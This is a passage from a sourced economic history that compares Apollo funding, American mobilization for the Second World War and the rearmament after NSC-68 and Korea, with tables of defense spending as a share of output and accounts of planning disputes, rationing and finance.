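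Comparing Apollo with Artemis, NASA's current program to return astronauts to the Moon, is a rough test of how much the rivalry mattered. Dreier writes that the United States funded Apollo "like a race it had to win" and puts the projected cost of Artemis through its first landing at about $105 billion, a little over a third of the Apollo figure. Since both programs have the same destination, the smaller budget suggests that the race drove much of Apollo's spending. But Artemis should also need less money because its engineers can use sixty years of rocket technology.

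Jobs probably helped maintain congressional support for Apollo, but they can't have been the main reason for it. California alone received 43% of the value of NASA's main contracts from 1961 to 1968, so the benefits were less evenly spread than the votes for the program. Congress also did not restore funding when the workforce shrank by about 165,000 between 1965 and 1968.

Congress showed signs of resistance well before the peak. For fiscal year 1964 NASA requested $5.7 billion, 55% more than it had received the year before, and Congress cut the request by $612 million, the largest cut in dollars of the agency's first decade. The cut came before the major American escalation in Vietnam, so the war can't explain it. Congress still increased the budget by 39%, and over the whole decade it granted about 95% of the money in NASA's official budget requests.

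By 1966 the opposition was stronger and came mainly from the White House. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history of the lunar spacecraft, reports that NASA asked for $5.58 billion for fiscal year 1967, President Lyndon Johnson reduced this to $5.012 billion, and Congress cut it to $4.968 billion. Johnson's Senate hearings had helped start the space program, but he now also had to pay for the Vietnam War and the Great Society, his expansion of social programs. *Chariots for Apollo* adds that successful Gemini and Saturn I flights had persuaded many Americans that the race was already won.

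The cuts mostly spared Apollo. For fiscal year 1968, Congress cut the Apollo request by 2%, even though a fire had killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967. It cut Apollo Applications, the program meant to find further uses for the same rockets and spacecraft, by 31%. Legislators were willing to finish what Kennedy had started but not to begin something of similar size. Apollo's fixed goal had made it easier to fund, but also gave the country a natural stopping point.

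In 1969 a group under Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed following Apollo with space stations, a base on the Moon, a crewed flight to Mars and a reusable space shuttle. Gawdiak and Fedor (1994) write in *NASA Historical Data Book* that only the shuttle won approval, in 1972 and in a cheaper form than NASA had wanted. They attribute the loss of public interest partly to NASA's own success and partly to the Vietnam War, which drew attention away and strained the budget. Apollo 17 made the last landing in December 1972. In its next budget proposal, NASA reported that Apollo had met its objectives and requested no further money for it.

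## American mobilization for the Second World War

The mobilization for the Second World War was the largest surge of public spending in American history. Military spending rose from about 2% of the country's output in 1940 to about 42% in 1943, roughly a hundred times the peak share of the Manhattan Project. In 1942 Congress approved far more military spending than the economy could support, and the government argued for most of that year over what to cut.

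### Shares of output, 1939 to 1946

Most published figures come from one of two series:

| Year | Defense purchases, calendar year (share of GNP) | Defense outlays, fiscal year (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 1% | – |
| 1940 | 2% | 1.7% |
| 1941 | 11% | 5.6% |
| 1942 | 31% | 17.8% |
| 1943 | **42%** | 37.0% |
| 1944 | **42%** | **37.8%** |
| 1945 | 35% | 37.5% |
| 1946 | 7% | 19.2% |

The calendar-year figures through 1944 come from Harrison (1998), *The economics of World War II*, and the last two come from the Commerce Department's national accounts. They use gross national product (GNP), an older measure of output nearly the same as GDP for the United States. The fiscal-year figures come from the federal budget's *Historical Tables*, where this series starts in 1940.

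While spending was climbing, the two series differed mainly because of timing. Fiscal year 1942 began in July 1941, five months before Pearl Harbor, so its share is 18%, compared with 31% for the calendar year. But timing can't explain the gap at the peak, because the fiscal-year share stayed between 37% and 38% for three years. Both series use an output figure of about $210 billion for 1944, but the national accounts show about $87 billion of defense purchases, while the budget tables show $79 billion of outlays. The national accounts probably include war spending that the budget tables list under other headings.

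Some sources give higher peaks. Harrison's share for 1944 rises to 45% when he values both spending and output at 1958 prices. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) gives 44% for 1945, but this covers all government purchases, including civilian ones. The fiscal-year series is better for comparison with American figures from the Korean War, which are also fiscal-year outlays. Harrison's series is better for comparing the United States with other countries in the Second World War.

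The buildup can be dated from Germany's invasion of France in May 1940, when President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military planes and Congress began to fund rearmament on a large scale, or from Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. From 1940 to 1943, the calendar-year share rose by 40 percentage points, or about 13 a year, and nearly tripled each year on average. From 1941 to 1943, it rose by 31 points, or about 15 a year, and nearly doubled each year on average. The largest one-year rise was 20 points, in 1942. The shares for the Manhattan Project and Apollo each rose by only about 0.13 points a year.

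Measuring the American buildup from Pearl Harbor makes it look faster because that leaves out a year and a half of preparation. About 15% of industrial production was already going to the war effort when Congress declared war, according to *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of the war administration. The government also had contracts, agencies and partly built factories that it could expand. 1940 is therefore a better starting point for estimating how fast a state can move from a peacetime economy.

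### Idle workers, idle plant and foreign orders

The United States began rearming with many unemployed workers and much unused factory capacity. Christopher Tassava, an economic historian, puts average unemployment from 1929 to 1939 at 13.3%, with about 5.3 million people still out of work in the summer of 1940. These figures count people on government work relief as employed; counting them as unemployed gives much higher figures. Harrison writes that in 1938 the American economy had far more unused capacity than those of the other major powers.

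The slack misled some planners. In 1939 a board of businessmen advised Roosevelt that the country could meet any conflict without expanding its steel or aluminum industries (Landon-Lane and Rockoff 1996, *The Paradox of Planning*). Alcoa, the dominant producer, tripled its aluminum output between 1941 and 1943, yet the metal was scarce for much of that time.

Foreign governments had paid for some of the early expansion. Britain and France began ordering American warplanes in 1938, and their orders financed new buildings at Pratt & Whitney's aircraft engine factory in Connecticut. When France surrendered, Britain took over the French contracts. Because of these orders, the American aircraft industry had experienced workers and new production lines before the U.S. government became its main customer. From March 1941, the United States paid for many of its allies' orders through Lend-Lease.

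By the time the United States entered the war, its economy had little slack left. Ilzetzki describes the economy as close to full employment in late 1941 and cites research that found no excess capacity left that year. This allows a comparison between a spending buildup that started with idle resources and one that started without them.

### New output and reduced civilian use

Harrison's inflation-adjusted estimates of total output and the military's share of it show roughly where the resources came from. The amounts below are in billions of 1990 dollars.

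| | 1940 | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 943 | 1,094 | 1,399 | 1,499 |
| Military | 19 | 120 | 602 | 675 |
| Everything else | 924 | 974 | 797 | 824 |

From 1940 to 1944, military use of output grew by $656 billion, while total output grew by $556 billion. New output therefore covered about 85% of the military increase, and cuts to nonmilitary uses covered the other 15%. From 1941 to 1943, new output covered only 63% of the military increase, and nonmilitary uses shrank by 18%.

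The surge looks fairly painless when dated from the fall of France, because the economy could put idle people and machines to work. After Pearl Harbor, more than a third of the added military spending came out of other uses. A state that began a similar surge at full employment should expect a share closer to that, or higher, since American output still grew by 28% in the two years after Pearl Harbor. Economists disagree about how much of that growth came from higher productivity.

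"Everything else" includes private investment as well as household consumption. Private investment fell by more than half between 1941 and 1943, as companies stopped building houses, shops and civilian factories. Families lost cars and appliances but not much food or clothing. The split is approximate because nobody can be sure how to value bombers relative to refrigerators when the government was the only buyer of bombers and had banned refrigerator production.

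### The feasibility dispute of 1942

After Pearl Harbor, Congress gave the military almost any sum it asked for. It appropriated nearly $100 billion for the war within six months and another $60 billion over the next four months. That $160 billion was about as much as the economy produced in 1942. The Army received $95 billion of it and the Navy $50 billion.

Procurement officers signed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942, roughly the value of everything the country had produced in 1940. Manufacturers accepted orders even when their plants were full, because prices were generous and they hoped to expand. The government spent only about $26 billion on defense in fiscal year 1942, which ended that June.

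The *Defensive War* history describes the resulting competition for materials and parts. Merchant shipbuilding took steel from the Navy, the Navy took aluminum from aircraft production, and synthetic rubber plants took valves from the escort ships that protected convoys. Some companies switched factories to new products even though the war effort needed their usual ones more. Locomotive works, for example, began making tanks while the railroads were short of locomotives.

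The War Production Board, which Roosevelt created in January 1942 under Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive, was responsible for sorting this out. Nelson set up a small Planning Committee with no operating duties and made the economist Robert Nathan its chairman. Simon Kuznets, who had led the development of American national income statistics in the 1930s, became its head of research. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) records the committee's debates.

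Unlike the military, which started from what it wanted, Nathan and Kuznets started from what the economy could produce. They estimated national income from the country's labor force and likely output, worked out how much of it could go to war, and checked the result against supplies of metals, workers and machine tools. At the committee's first meeting, in February, Nathan estimated national income in 1942 at $105 to $110 billion. Of this, $40 billion could go to munitions and war construction and about $7 billion to soldiers' pay and food. For 1943 the figures were $125 billion, $60 billion and $10 billion.

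The military's goals were already higher and still growing. Planned munitions production for 1942 rose from about $35 billion in December 1941 to $47 billion in February and $62 billion in mid-March. The goal for 1943 was $110 billion, or almost 90% of the national income the committee expected.

The committee also checked its estimates against current spending. In January and February 1942 the government was spending about $2.5 billion a month, or $30 billion a year, on munitions, military construction, pay and food. Kuznets calculated that even the lower goals required an average of $4 billion a month for the year and about $6 billion a month by December, so the economists were already assuming that war spending would more than double within the year.

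On March 17 the committee and the Board's statisticians advised Nelson to cut the goals to $40 billion for 1942 and $60 billion for 1943, and to stop signing most contracts for new factories. They argued that impossible goals would reduce useful output. A plant that could not open until 1944 would use steel that could have gone into ships in 1942. A tank factory ahead of schedule would use materials needed for the guns, leaving the Army with tanks it couldn't use.

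The military cut its supply plans in 1942, but slowly. *Full Tide of War*, another part of the Bureau of the Budget's history, reports that the Army's supply program for that year fell from $62 billion in February to $38 billion in late May, rose to $40 billion in September and fell to $31 billion in November. The November figure, set when the year was almost over, was close to what industry had actually delivered.

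The main dispute was whether American industry could equip a decisive invasion of Europe in 1943, according to the Hoover Institution's review of Jim Lacey's history, *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*. General George Marshall, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson and General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, thought it could. Kuznets finished a longer analysis in August, and Nathan sent it to the military with a proposal for a high-level body to set production goals and strategy together. Somervell rejected both and wrote that such work should be hidden from thoughtful people, a remark that gave Lacey's book its title.

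Somervell's side had some reasonable concerns. Generals needed more equipment than they were sure to use, and high goals had pushed industry to do things that experts had thought impossible. Changing the goals would also force the Army to recalculate its whole supply program. But Somervell conceded in October that production for 1942 would probably run about three months late, which supported the economists' case.

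By then the committee had raised its estimate for 1943 from $60 billion to $75 billion. The military wanted $92 billion, or $97 billion with the work left over from 1942. Kuznets pointed out that aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies would take $49 billion of the $75 billion if Roosevelt protected them. All other programs would have to shrink from $48 billion to $26 billion, and the ground army would bear most of the cut. Kuznets also suggested that the military could keep its official goals but deliver them three months later, which would have the same practical effect as a cut and might face less opposition.

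The Board endorsed the economists' conclusion on October 13. Six days later Nelson gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff the $75 billion figure and asked which programs could wait until 1944. In late November the Joint Chiefs reduced the 1943 program to about $80 billion, mainly by cutting equipment for the ground army.

| When | Program year | Military goal ($bn) | Economists' estimate ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
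| March 1942 | 1942 | 62 | 40 |
| March 1942 | 1943 | 110 | 60 |
| October 1942 | 1943 | 92 to 97 | 75 |
| November 1942 | 1943 | about 80 | 75 |

*Full Tide of War* gives a higher total for the 1943 goals, $115 billion, probably because it counts more kinds of spending. HistoryNet describes the outcome as a compromise in which the military accepted that its goals should not far exceed the estimated maximum, and Nelson agreed to a new system for distributing metals. Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, treats the dispute as a key step in determining the size of the American forces.

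The economists were more accurate than the military, but they weren't always right. Industry beat their $40 billion estimate for 1942 by about 10%. Ilzetzki also notes that Nathan and Kuznets had doubted the country could meet Roosevelt's goal of 50,000 planes, and the aircraft industry built about twice that many in 1944 alone. But aircraft planners recommended a goal of 125,000 planes for 1943 when the Board expected plants to have room for about 112,000 at most, and that year's schedule eventually fell to 86,000.

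### Priority ratings and the Controlled Materials Plan

The government first tried to direct scarce materials with priority ratings, the system under which the Manhattan District received its AAA orders. In 1940 ratings ran from A-1 down through the B and C grades, and an Army or Navy contractor could pass its rating on to its suppliers.

Priority ratings worked only while high ratings were rare. An official who gave a contract the top rating could not be blamed if it ran late, so officials gave top ratings to almost everything. By November 1941 the top rating, A-1, was so common that the government split it into ten levels, and it later added AA and AAA above them. The ratings also did not limit quantity, so contractors could hold top-rated claims to more copper than existed. Officials came to call a rating a "hunting license". In the summer of 1942 scores of production lines shut down briefly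 because some part or metal had not arrived.

Nelson's next attempt, the Production Requirements Plan, required each metal-using company to report its orders and stocks to Washington, which then decided how much material the company could buy. The plan became compulsory for the third quarter of 1942 and covered about 30,000 plants. It revealed large hoards of materials, but the Board did not have enough staff to make decisions for so many plants.

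In November 1942, Ferdinand Eberstadt announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which replaced the Production Requirements Plan. Eberstadt was an investment banker whom Donald Nelson had brought to the War Production Board from the Army-Navy Munitions Board. His plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminum, since almost every weapon needed at least one of them. The Army, Navy and other claimant agencies told the War Production Board how much of each metal they needed for the coming quarter. The Board compared these requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment. Each agency divided its allotment among its main contractors, who passed shares on to their suppliers along with their orders. Steel mills filled only orders that came with an allotment number.

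For the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, against an expected supply of 15.4 million. The Board allotted 16.7 million. The agencies had to decide which programs to cut, so the Board no longer had to judge the needs of every plant.

Many historians have credited the plan with the success of American war production. Eliot Janeway, whose 1951 account was the most influential, noted that munitions output nearly doubled between 1942, before the plan, and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff tested this claim with monthly data and found that the timing doesn't fit. The plan became compulsory in July 1943, when munitions output was already at 86% of its wartime peak. In their statistical tests, growth sped up in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944 for most types of weapon, with no general acceleration when the plan took effect.

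They also found that agencies and contractors did not use all their allotments, which suggests that metals were no longer very scarce. Part of the reason may be that the Joint Chiefs had already cut the 1943 program. The plan could still have reduced waste, but the evidence that it affected total output is weak. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilization to a gold rush, in which companies and workers moved quickly because the government offered high prices and wages.

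Rationing three metals also did not ensure that components arrived on time. A shipyard could have all its steel and still wait for valves or motors, and suppliers filled orders with the same priority rating by date, regardless of urgency. The Board was already scheduling the production and distribution of some scarce components, such as machine tools and compressors, and it extended this scheduling to others in February 1943.

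### Car plants and government factories

The car industry was the largest reserve of manufacturing capacity, but its companies did not want to give up a profitable civilian market. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Gearing Up Victory* lists this reluctance among the main obstacles to mobilization. Americans bought cars in large numbers throughout 1941, when manufacturers built about 3.8 million. The War Production Board ended civilian car production in February 1942, which freed steel, rubber, machine tools and hundreds of thousands of workers.

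Car makers could produce military trucks with much of their existing equipment, but bombers required different tools and far larger buildings. Ford began building a bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in 1941 and did not reach full output there until 1944. Much of what people call the conversion of the car industry was therefore car companies using their managers and engineers to run new plants.

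The government paid for most of these plants. Companies feared that war factories would be worthless once the fighting stopped, so the federal Defense Plant Corporation built or bought factories and leased them to private operators. Alcoa, for example, had hesitated to expand in the late 1930s but moved quickly once these contracts offered good profits at little risk. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* cites an estimate that government investment raised the economy's productive capacity by as much as 50%.

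Some of this money was wasted. New contracts in the first half of 1942 included $12.6 billion for industrial expansion, and the Planning Committee warned in March, May and June that the country was building factories it would never have the workers or materials to run. The Board's controls initially did little because projects the military requested received automatic approval. New projects fell sharply only after mid-1942.

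### Prices, rationing and finance

Heavy military spending raised household incomes while leaving fewer goods to buy, which put upward pressure on prices. In January 1942 Congress gave the Office of Price Administration legal power to control prices, and that spring the agency capped most consumer prices. The National War Labor Board controlled wages. Consumer prices rose by about 30% between 1939 and 1945, mostly before the middle of 1943. They rose by another third in the three years after the war, as the government lifted its controls, so the controls had only delayed some of the inflation.

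Price ceilings cause shortages unless the government also decides who gets the goods. Officials rationed gasoline nationwide from late 1942, mainly to save tires, because Japan had captured the main sources of natural rubber. In the spring of 1943 they added shoes, meat and processed foods. Aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers were exempt from price controls, according to Ilzetzki, but the government limited their profits and often renegotiated contracts after delivery.

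Taxes paid for a little over two-fifths of federal spending from fiscal year 1942 through 1945, according to the *Historical Tables*. Congress extended the income tax from the well-off to most workers. About 4 million people owed it in 1939 and more than 40 million in 1945, and from 1943 employers deducted it from wages. The government borrowed most of the rest by selling bonds to households, companies and banks. Bond sales also absorbed money that people might have spent on scarce goods, except where the Federal Reserve bought the bonds with newly created money. Federal debt held by the public grew from 44% of GDP in 1940 to more than 100% in 1946.

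### How far other countries went

Other countries devoted much larger shares of their output to the war. The table uses Harrison's figures, which run through 1944.

| Country | Peak share of national output | Peak year | Largest two-year rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 23% | 1941 | 15 |
| United States | 42% | 1943–44 | 31 |
| Britain | 55% | 1943 | 38 |
| Soviet Union | 61% | 1942–43 | 44 |
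| Germany | 70% | 1943 | 29 |
| Japan | 76% | 1944 | 43 |

The definitions of output differ a little between countries, and the Soviet figures use prewar prices. There is no German figure for 1944, but Harrison thinks the share probably reached three-quarters before the economy collapsed. The highest share in any of these states was therefore about 75%, and both countries that reached it were losing the war and close to economic ruin. The British and Soviet peaks, at 55% to 61%, are a better guide to what a state could sustain for a few years when its survival was at stake.

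Even those shares depended partly on outside resources. American supplies let Britain and the Soviet Union put more of their own workers into the armed forces and weapons factories. Germany took 30% to 40% of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway.

A high military share of output can also reflect a shrinking economy. The Soviet share rose from 28% in 1941 to 61% in 1942, but German armies were occupying the west of the country and total output fell by about a quarter. If output had stayed at its 1941 level, the same military spending would have been about 47% of it, so some 14 of the 33 percentage points came from the loss of civilian production.

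The United States probably could have gone above 42%. It began cutting munitions orders in late 1943 because it expected to have enough to win. It also had by far the largest economy, so a smaller share of output produced a larger military effort. By Harrison's estimates, 43% of American output in 1943 was about twice as much as 70% of German output. Gropman writes in *Industrial Mobilization* that American munitions production at its peak almost equaled that of all the other countries in the war combined.

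## American rearmament after NSC-68 and the invasion of South Korea

The United States cut military spending from more than 37% of GDP at the end of the Second World War to 3.6% by fiscal year 1948. It rearmed in the early 1950s, raising the share from 5.0% to 14.1% in three years. This surge was far smaller than the one after 1940, but it began when few workers were idle, and much of the money went to preparing for a possible war with the Soviet Union rather than to the war in Korea.

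### A buildup without a price

In September 1949 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, at least two years earlier than their experts had predicted. A month later Mao Zedong's Communists took power in China. President Harry Truman responded in January 1950 by ordering work on a hydrogen bomb and a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, head of the State Department's planning staff, led the group that wrote the review. The secret paper, the National Security Council's *NSC-68* (1950), went to Truman on April 7.

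NSC-68, written by Nitze's group, warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack within four or five years. It called for a rapid buildup of nuclear and conventional forces. It noted that the United States was spending about 6% of its output on the military and could spend more than 50% in an emergency.

NSC-68 contained no cost estimate. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (2000), the group that wrote it privately thought that about $40 billion a year was right. That was about 15% of GDP and three times the $13 billion limit that Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson had promised Truman to keep. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the omission was deliberate, because the paper's purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of top government". Truman sent the paper to the National Security Council for more study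 and asked what programs it would involve and what they would probably cost.

### From the invasion to China's entry

Truman had been holding military budgets down for years. For fiscal year 1950, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson's predecessor had asked for about $18 billion and received $13.3 billion, according to Time's *Background For War*. *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race* (Ojserkis 2014) reports that in May 1950 Truman sent Congress the lowest military budget proposal since 1945 and asked Johnson to look for another half a billion dollars in cuts. The House added $383 million, and a Senate subcommittee proposed raising the total to $15.6 billion.

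North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25. Truman took the attack as a sign that the Soviet Union was now willing to let its allies use force, perhaps next in divided Germany. On July 19 he announced that he would ask for another $10 billion. Over the following year Congress passed four laws with military money for fiscal year 1951:

| Law | Final passage or signing | Military funds ($ billion) |
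|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | September 6, 1950 | 14.7 |
| First supplemental | September 27, 1950 | 11.7 |
| Second supplemental | January 1951 | 16.8 |
| Fourth supplemental | May 31, 1951 | 6.4 |

The third supplemental contained no money for the armed forces. Ojserkis gives a total of $48.2 billion for the year, slightly less than the sum of the four laws, probably because of a difference in how the regular budget is counted.

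Truman wanted a larger military but did not trust it with money. In July he told his budget director not to give the generals "any more money than necessary". In the autumn, when the war seemed nearly won, he had the budget office cut the second supplemental request to $10.9 billion, a little over half of what the Joint Chiefs of Staff had first planned. Chinese forces attacked in strength on November 25, and within a week Truman had raised the request to $16.8 billion.

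The invasion of South Korea had produced a large surge in funding even before the Chinese attack. By then Congress had provided $26.4 billion and Truman was preparing to ask for $10.9 billion more, for a total of almost three times the previous year's budget.

China's entry into the war had more effect on the following year's budget. In mid-November the Joint Chiefs expected to need almost $40 billion for fiscal year 1952. On December 9 Truman wrote in his diary, "It looks like World War III is here," according to the Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III*. By late December officials were discussing $60 billion, and Congress eventually provided about that much. A revised plan, NSC-68/4, also moved the date for completing the buildup from mid-1954 to mid-1952.

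### Whether the paper or the war caused the surge

Many historians have traced the buildup to NSC-68 and the officials who wrote it. Ojserkis argues instead that the Korean War was decisive, because it changed Truman's view of what the Soviet Union might do in Europe. In July 1951 Truman told Congress that the country would have rearmed without the war, though on a smaller scale. But in January 1953 he told a journalist that the invasion was Stalin's greatest error, because without it the United States would have disarmed completely, as it had after the First World War.

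The timing supports Ojserkis. When North Korea invaded, Truman had known about the Soviet bomb for nine months and had received NSC-68 eleven weeks earlier, yet he was still looking for cuts. But eleven weeks is a short time for a government to act on such a paper, and Truman had asked what it would cost, not rejected it. The Air Force historian Herman Wolk, writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine, thinks Truman would probably have approved some increase without the war, but not the huge one that followed. The small additions Congress was already making also support this view.

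NSC-68 probably had more influence on what the money was for. When the invasion came, officials already had its case for a worldwide buildup, and they then turned it into targets for divisions, ships and aircraft. These targets became the starting point for the fiscal 1952 to 1955 budgets. Without the paper, Congress might have paid for the war in Korea and done much less in Europe.

### Authority and outlays

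The first column of budgets in the table below comes from the Wilson Center and excludes military aid to other countries. The other figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Budget for FY2002* (2002) and cover national defense as a whole, including atomic weapons.

| Fiscal year | Military budget ($bn) | Budget authority, all defense ($bn) | Outlays, all defense ($bn) | Outlays as share of GDP |
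|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 13 | 16.5 | 13.7 | 5.0% |
| 1951 | 48 | 57.8 | 23.6 | 7.3% |
| 1952 | **60** | **67.5** | 46.1 | 13.2% |
| 1953 | 47 | 56.9 | **52.8** | **14.1%** |
| 1954 | – | 38.7 | 49.3 | 13.0% |
| 1955 | – | 32.9 | 42.7 | 10.8% |

The 14.1% for 1953 is higher than the Department of Defense's own figure of 11.4% because it includes defense programs outside the department.

Budget authority peaked a year before outlays, but the gap between them was widest at the start. In fiscal year 1951, authority grew to three and a half times its previous level while outlays rose by 72%. New authority that year equaled 18% of GDP, a larger share than outlays reached in any year of the Korean War. From 1951 to 1953, Congress granted $182 billion in new authority and agencies paid out $123 billion. In 1954 and 1955, outlays exceeded new authority because agencies were still paying for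 earlier orders.

In an April 1951 letter to Congress, published by the American Presidency Project, Truman asked for $60.7 billion for fiscal year 1952 but predicted that the military would spend only $39.5 billion that year.

Between fiscal years 1950 and 1953, US defense spending as a share of GDP rose by about 3 percentage points a year. The largest increase was in 1952, at almost 6 points. Between fiscal years 1940 and 1943, the share rose four times as fast, by about 12 points a year.

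Calendar-year figures make the surge look faster. Hickman (1955), in *The Korean Expansion*, puts security spending at 6.4% of national output in 1950, 11.3% in 1951 and 14.1% in both 1952 and 1953. The share reached its highest level in 1952, the second full year after the invasion. Hickman compares the size of the 1951 effort to that of 1941, when the United States was neutral for most of the year.

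### Fighting in Korea and arming for Europe

If most of the new money had gone to the fighting in Korea, the case would be a poor guide to what a state might spend on a long-term program in peacetime. The budgets do not clearly separate spending on the war from spending on the longer-term buildup. The first supplemental appropriation, for example, helped pay for both operations in Korea and a larger Air Force.

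The estimates from November 1950 are some evidence of the split. The Joint Chiefs had lowered their plans because they expected the war to end soon, yet they still wanted almost $40 billion for fiscal year 1952, three times the 1950 budget and two-thirds of what Congress finally provided. Ojserkis attributes the increase in that estimate to the global buildup, not to costs in Korea.

Spending after the war supports a similar estimate. The armistice came in July 1953, and by fiscal year 1956 defense outlays had fallen to about 10% of GDP, where they stayed for several years. About 5 of the 9 percentage points that the surge had added remained. The 4 points that disappeared are only a rough estimate of the cost of the fighting, since part of the fall came from ending one-time equipment purchases and shrinking the Army. But it is reasonable to treat the general buildup as a rise from 5% to about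 10% of GDP, or a little under 2 points a year.

U.S. defense spending on weapons, buildings and other physical capital rose from $2.1 billion in fiscal year 1950 to $20.6 billion in 1953, according to government budget tables. This increase made up almost half of the total rise in defense outlays.

Even the part of the buildup meant for Europe depended on fear the Korean War had created. Truman kept pushing for it after armistice talks began in July 1951, telling Congress that Soviet intentions had not changed. Yet a government with only a warning like NSC-68, and no fighting anywhere, might have found it much harder to secure the same 5-point increase.

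### Taxes, the surplus and the Federal Reserve

Truman wanted to finance the buildup mainly with taxes, a policy he called "pay as you go". Congress passed three increases. The first, in September 1950, raised taxes on personal and corporate income. In January 1951 Congress raised the regular corporate tax rate to 47% and added a tax of up to 77% on "excess" profits, meaning profits well above what a company had earned in the late 1940s. In October 1951 it raised personal income taxes by about 12% and increased some other taxes, to bring in another $5.75 billion a year. Congress refused a further large increase in 1952.

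The early budget results were better than Truman had expected. In January 1951 he forecast a combined deficit of $19.2 billion for fiscal years 1951 and 1952 if tax rates stayed the same, according to Time's *The Presidency*. But the federal budget's *Historical Tables* show a surplus of $6.1 billion in 1951 and a deficit of $1.5 billion in 1952. About three-quarters of the improvement came from higher revenue, thanks to new taxes, a booming economy and rising prices. The rest came from lower spending than he had forecast.

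The 1951 surplus is weak evidence that the country could easily afford the buildup, because taxpayers were already paying more while most of the bills for weapons had not yet arrived. By fiscal year 1953, when those bills had arrived, the government was running a deficit of $6.5 billion.

Taxes also covered less of the buildup than "pay as you go" suggests. The 4lights blog post *We used to pay for surges in defense spending* calculates that taxes rose by 4.0 percentage points of GDP from 1950 to 1953, while defense spending rose by about 9. Most of the difference came from other federal spending, which fell as a share of GDP. The Census Bureau's *National Defense and Veterans* (2003) lists defense as 32% of federal outlays in 1950 and 69% in 1953, which implies that all other federal spending fell from about 10.5% of GDP to 6.2%.

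Much of that fall required little sacrifice. Spending on veterans dropped from $8.8 billion to $4.5 billion as the benefits Congress had granted after the Second World War wound down. Truman also gave up on expanding social programs, including government health insurance for the elderly, though Congress would probably have rejected the expansion anyway. A government without a large program already shrinking would have to tax or borrow more to match this surge.

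The buildup also ended a wartime arrangement for cheap borrowing. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had promised during the Second World War to keep interest rates on government bonds low, and it was still creating money to buy bonds for that purpose. This fed inflation, and as prices rose after June 1950, Federal Reserve officials wanted to stop. Truman and the Treasury resisted because they expected to borrow for rearmament. In March 1951 the Treasury and the Federal Reserve announced an agreement known as the Accord, which freed the Federal Reserve to let interest rates rise.

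### Inflation before the spending

Prices rose long before the government had spent much of the new money. In the spring of 1950 the economy was already growing quickly, and only 5% of the labor force was unemployed. When the Korean War began, Americans remembered the shortages of the Second World War and rushed to buy cars, appliances and other durable goods before the government could ration them or prices could climb.

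In roughly the year after the invasion, wholesale prices rose by 16% and the cost of living by 9%. Defense outlays rose by only $10 billion in fiscal year 1951, about 3% of GDP, and much of that increase came after the buying had started.

Hickman explains how a buildup can stimulate an economy before the government pays for it. A manufacturer with a new contract buys materials and starts work, so production rises while the unfinished goods are still in its inventory. Other companies expand their factories because they expect orders or because the government offers them tax breaks and loans. The announcement can also lead households and businesses to buy early. Hickman thinks this last effect was very important in the first nine months after the invasion.

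Inflation also hurt the military. A Senate report found that the prices of eleven raw materials used by the armed forces had risen by an average of 72% between April and December 1950. In December, the Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that inflation had already reduced the value of the money appropriated since the war began by $3 billion, or roughly a ninth.

### The Defense Production Act

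Truman asked for new economic powers in July 1950, and Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September. The act let the president allocate scarce materials, expand supplies through loans and guaranteed purchases, and make companies fill military orders before civilian ones. It also let him restrict credit and control prices and wages. Congress soon let the price and wage controls expire, but it repeatedly renewed the powers over orders, materials and industrial expansion.

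Truman at first hesitated to use the price controls. In December 1950 he created the Office of Defense Mobilization to direct the program and put Charles E. Wilson, the head of General Electric, in charge. The government froze most prices and wages on January 26, 1951, seven months after the invasion. Under the wage freeze, no baseball team could pay a player more than the team's highest salary of 1950.

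Inflation then slowed sharply. Retail prices were fairly stable until September, and wholesale prices fell from March 1951 to April 1952. The freeze may have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the Accord, which came five weeks later, and the end of the buying wave. A mobilization report from the spring of 1952, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, suggests that weaker demand was a large part of the reason. Adjusted for inflation, consumers bought slightly less in 1951 than in 1950. By 1952 some goods were selling so far below their legal maximum prices that officials planned to suspend the limits, which could hardly have been holding those prices down.

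The government brought back the Controlled Materials Plan from the Second World War. Rearmament led Chrysler, Studebaker and Packard to cut production by about 20% in January 1951, and more cuts and layoffs followed that summer.

The civilian economy still fared much better than it had after Pearl Harbor, when nonmilitary output shrank by almost a fifth in two years. GDP minus defense outlays grew by 23% in current dollars from fiscal year 1950 to 1953, while consumer prices rose by about half as much. Ojserkis writes that the nondefense economy shrank during the Korean buildup after adjusting for inflation, which seems too pessimistic for the period as a whole. Average income after taxes and inflation rose by only 3% between the last quarter before the war and the end of 1952. Most of the benefit of economic growth went to rearmament, but the country as a whole did not have to consume less.

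### Machine tools and missed deliveries

Industry had some advantages it had lacked in 1940. By early 1952 its total capacity was about twice the 1940 level, and some factories from the last war were standing empty. Time's *Marching Orders* reports that when the Army urgently needed tanks in the summer of 1950, it turned to General Motors' Cadillac division, which planned to build them in a Cleveland bomber plant idle since 1945. The government also let companies deduct the cost of approved new factories from their taxable income over five years, instead of the usual ten to twenty-five or more. Private companies paid for most of the resulting expansion.

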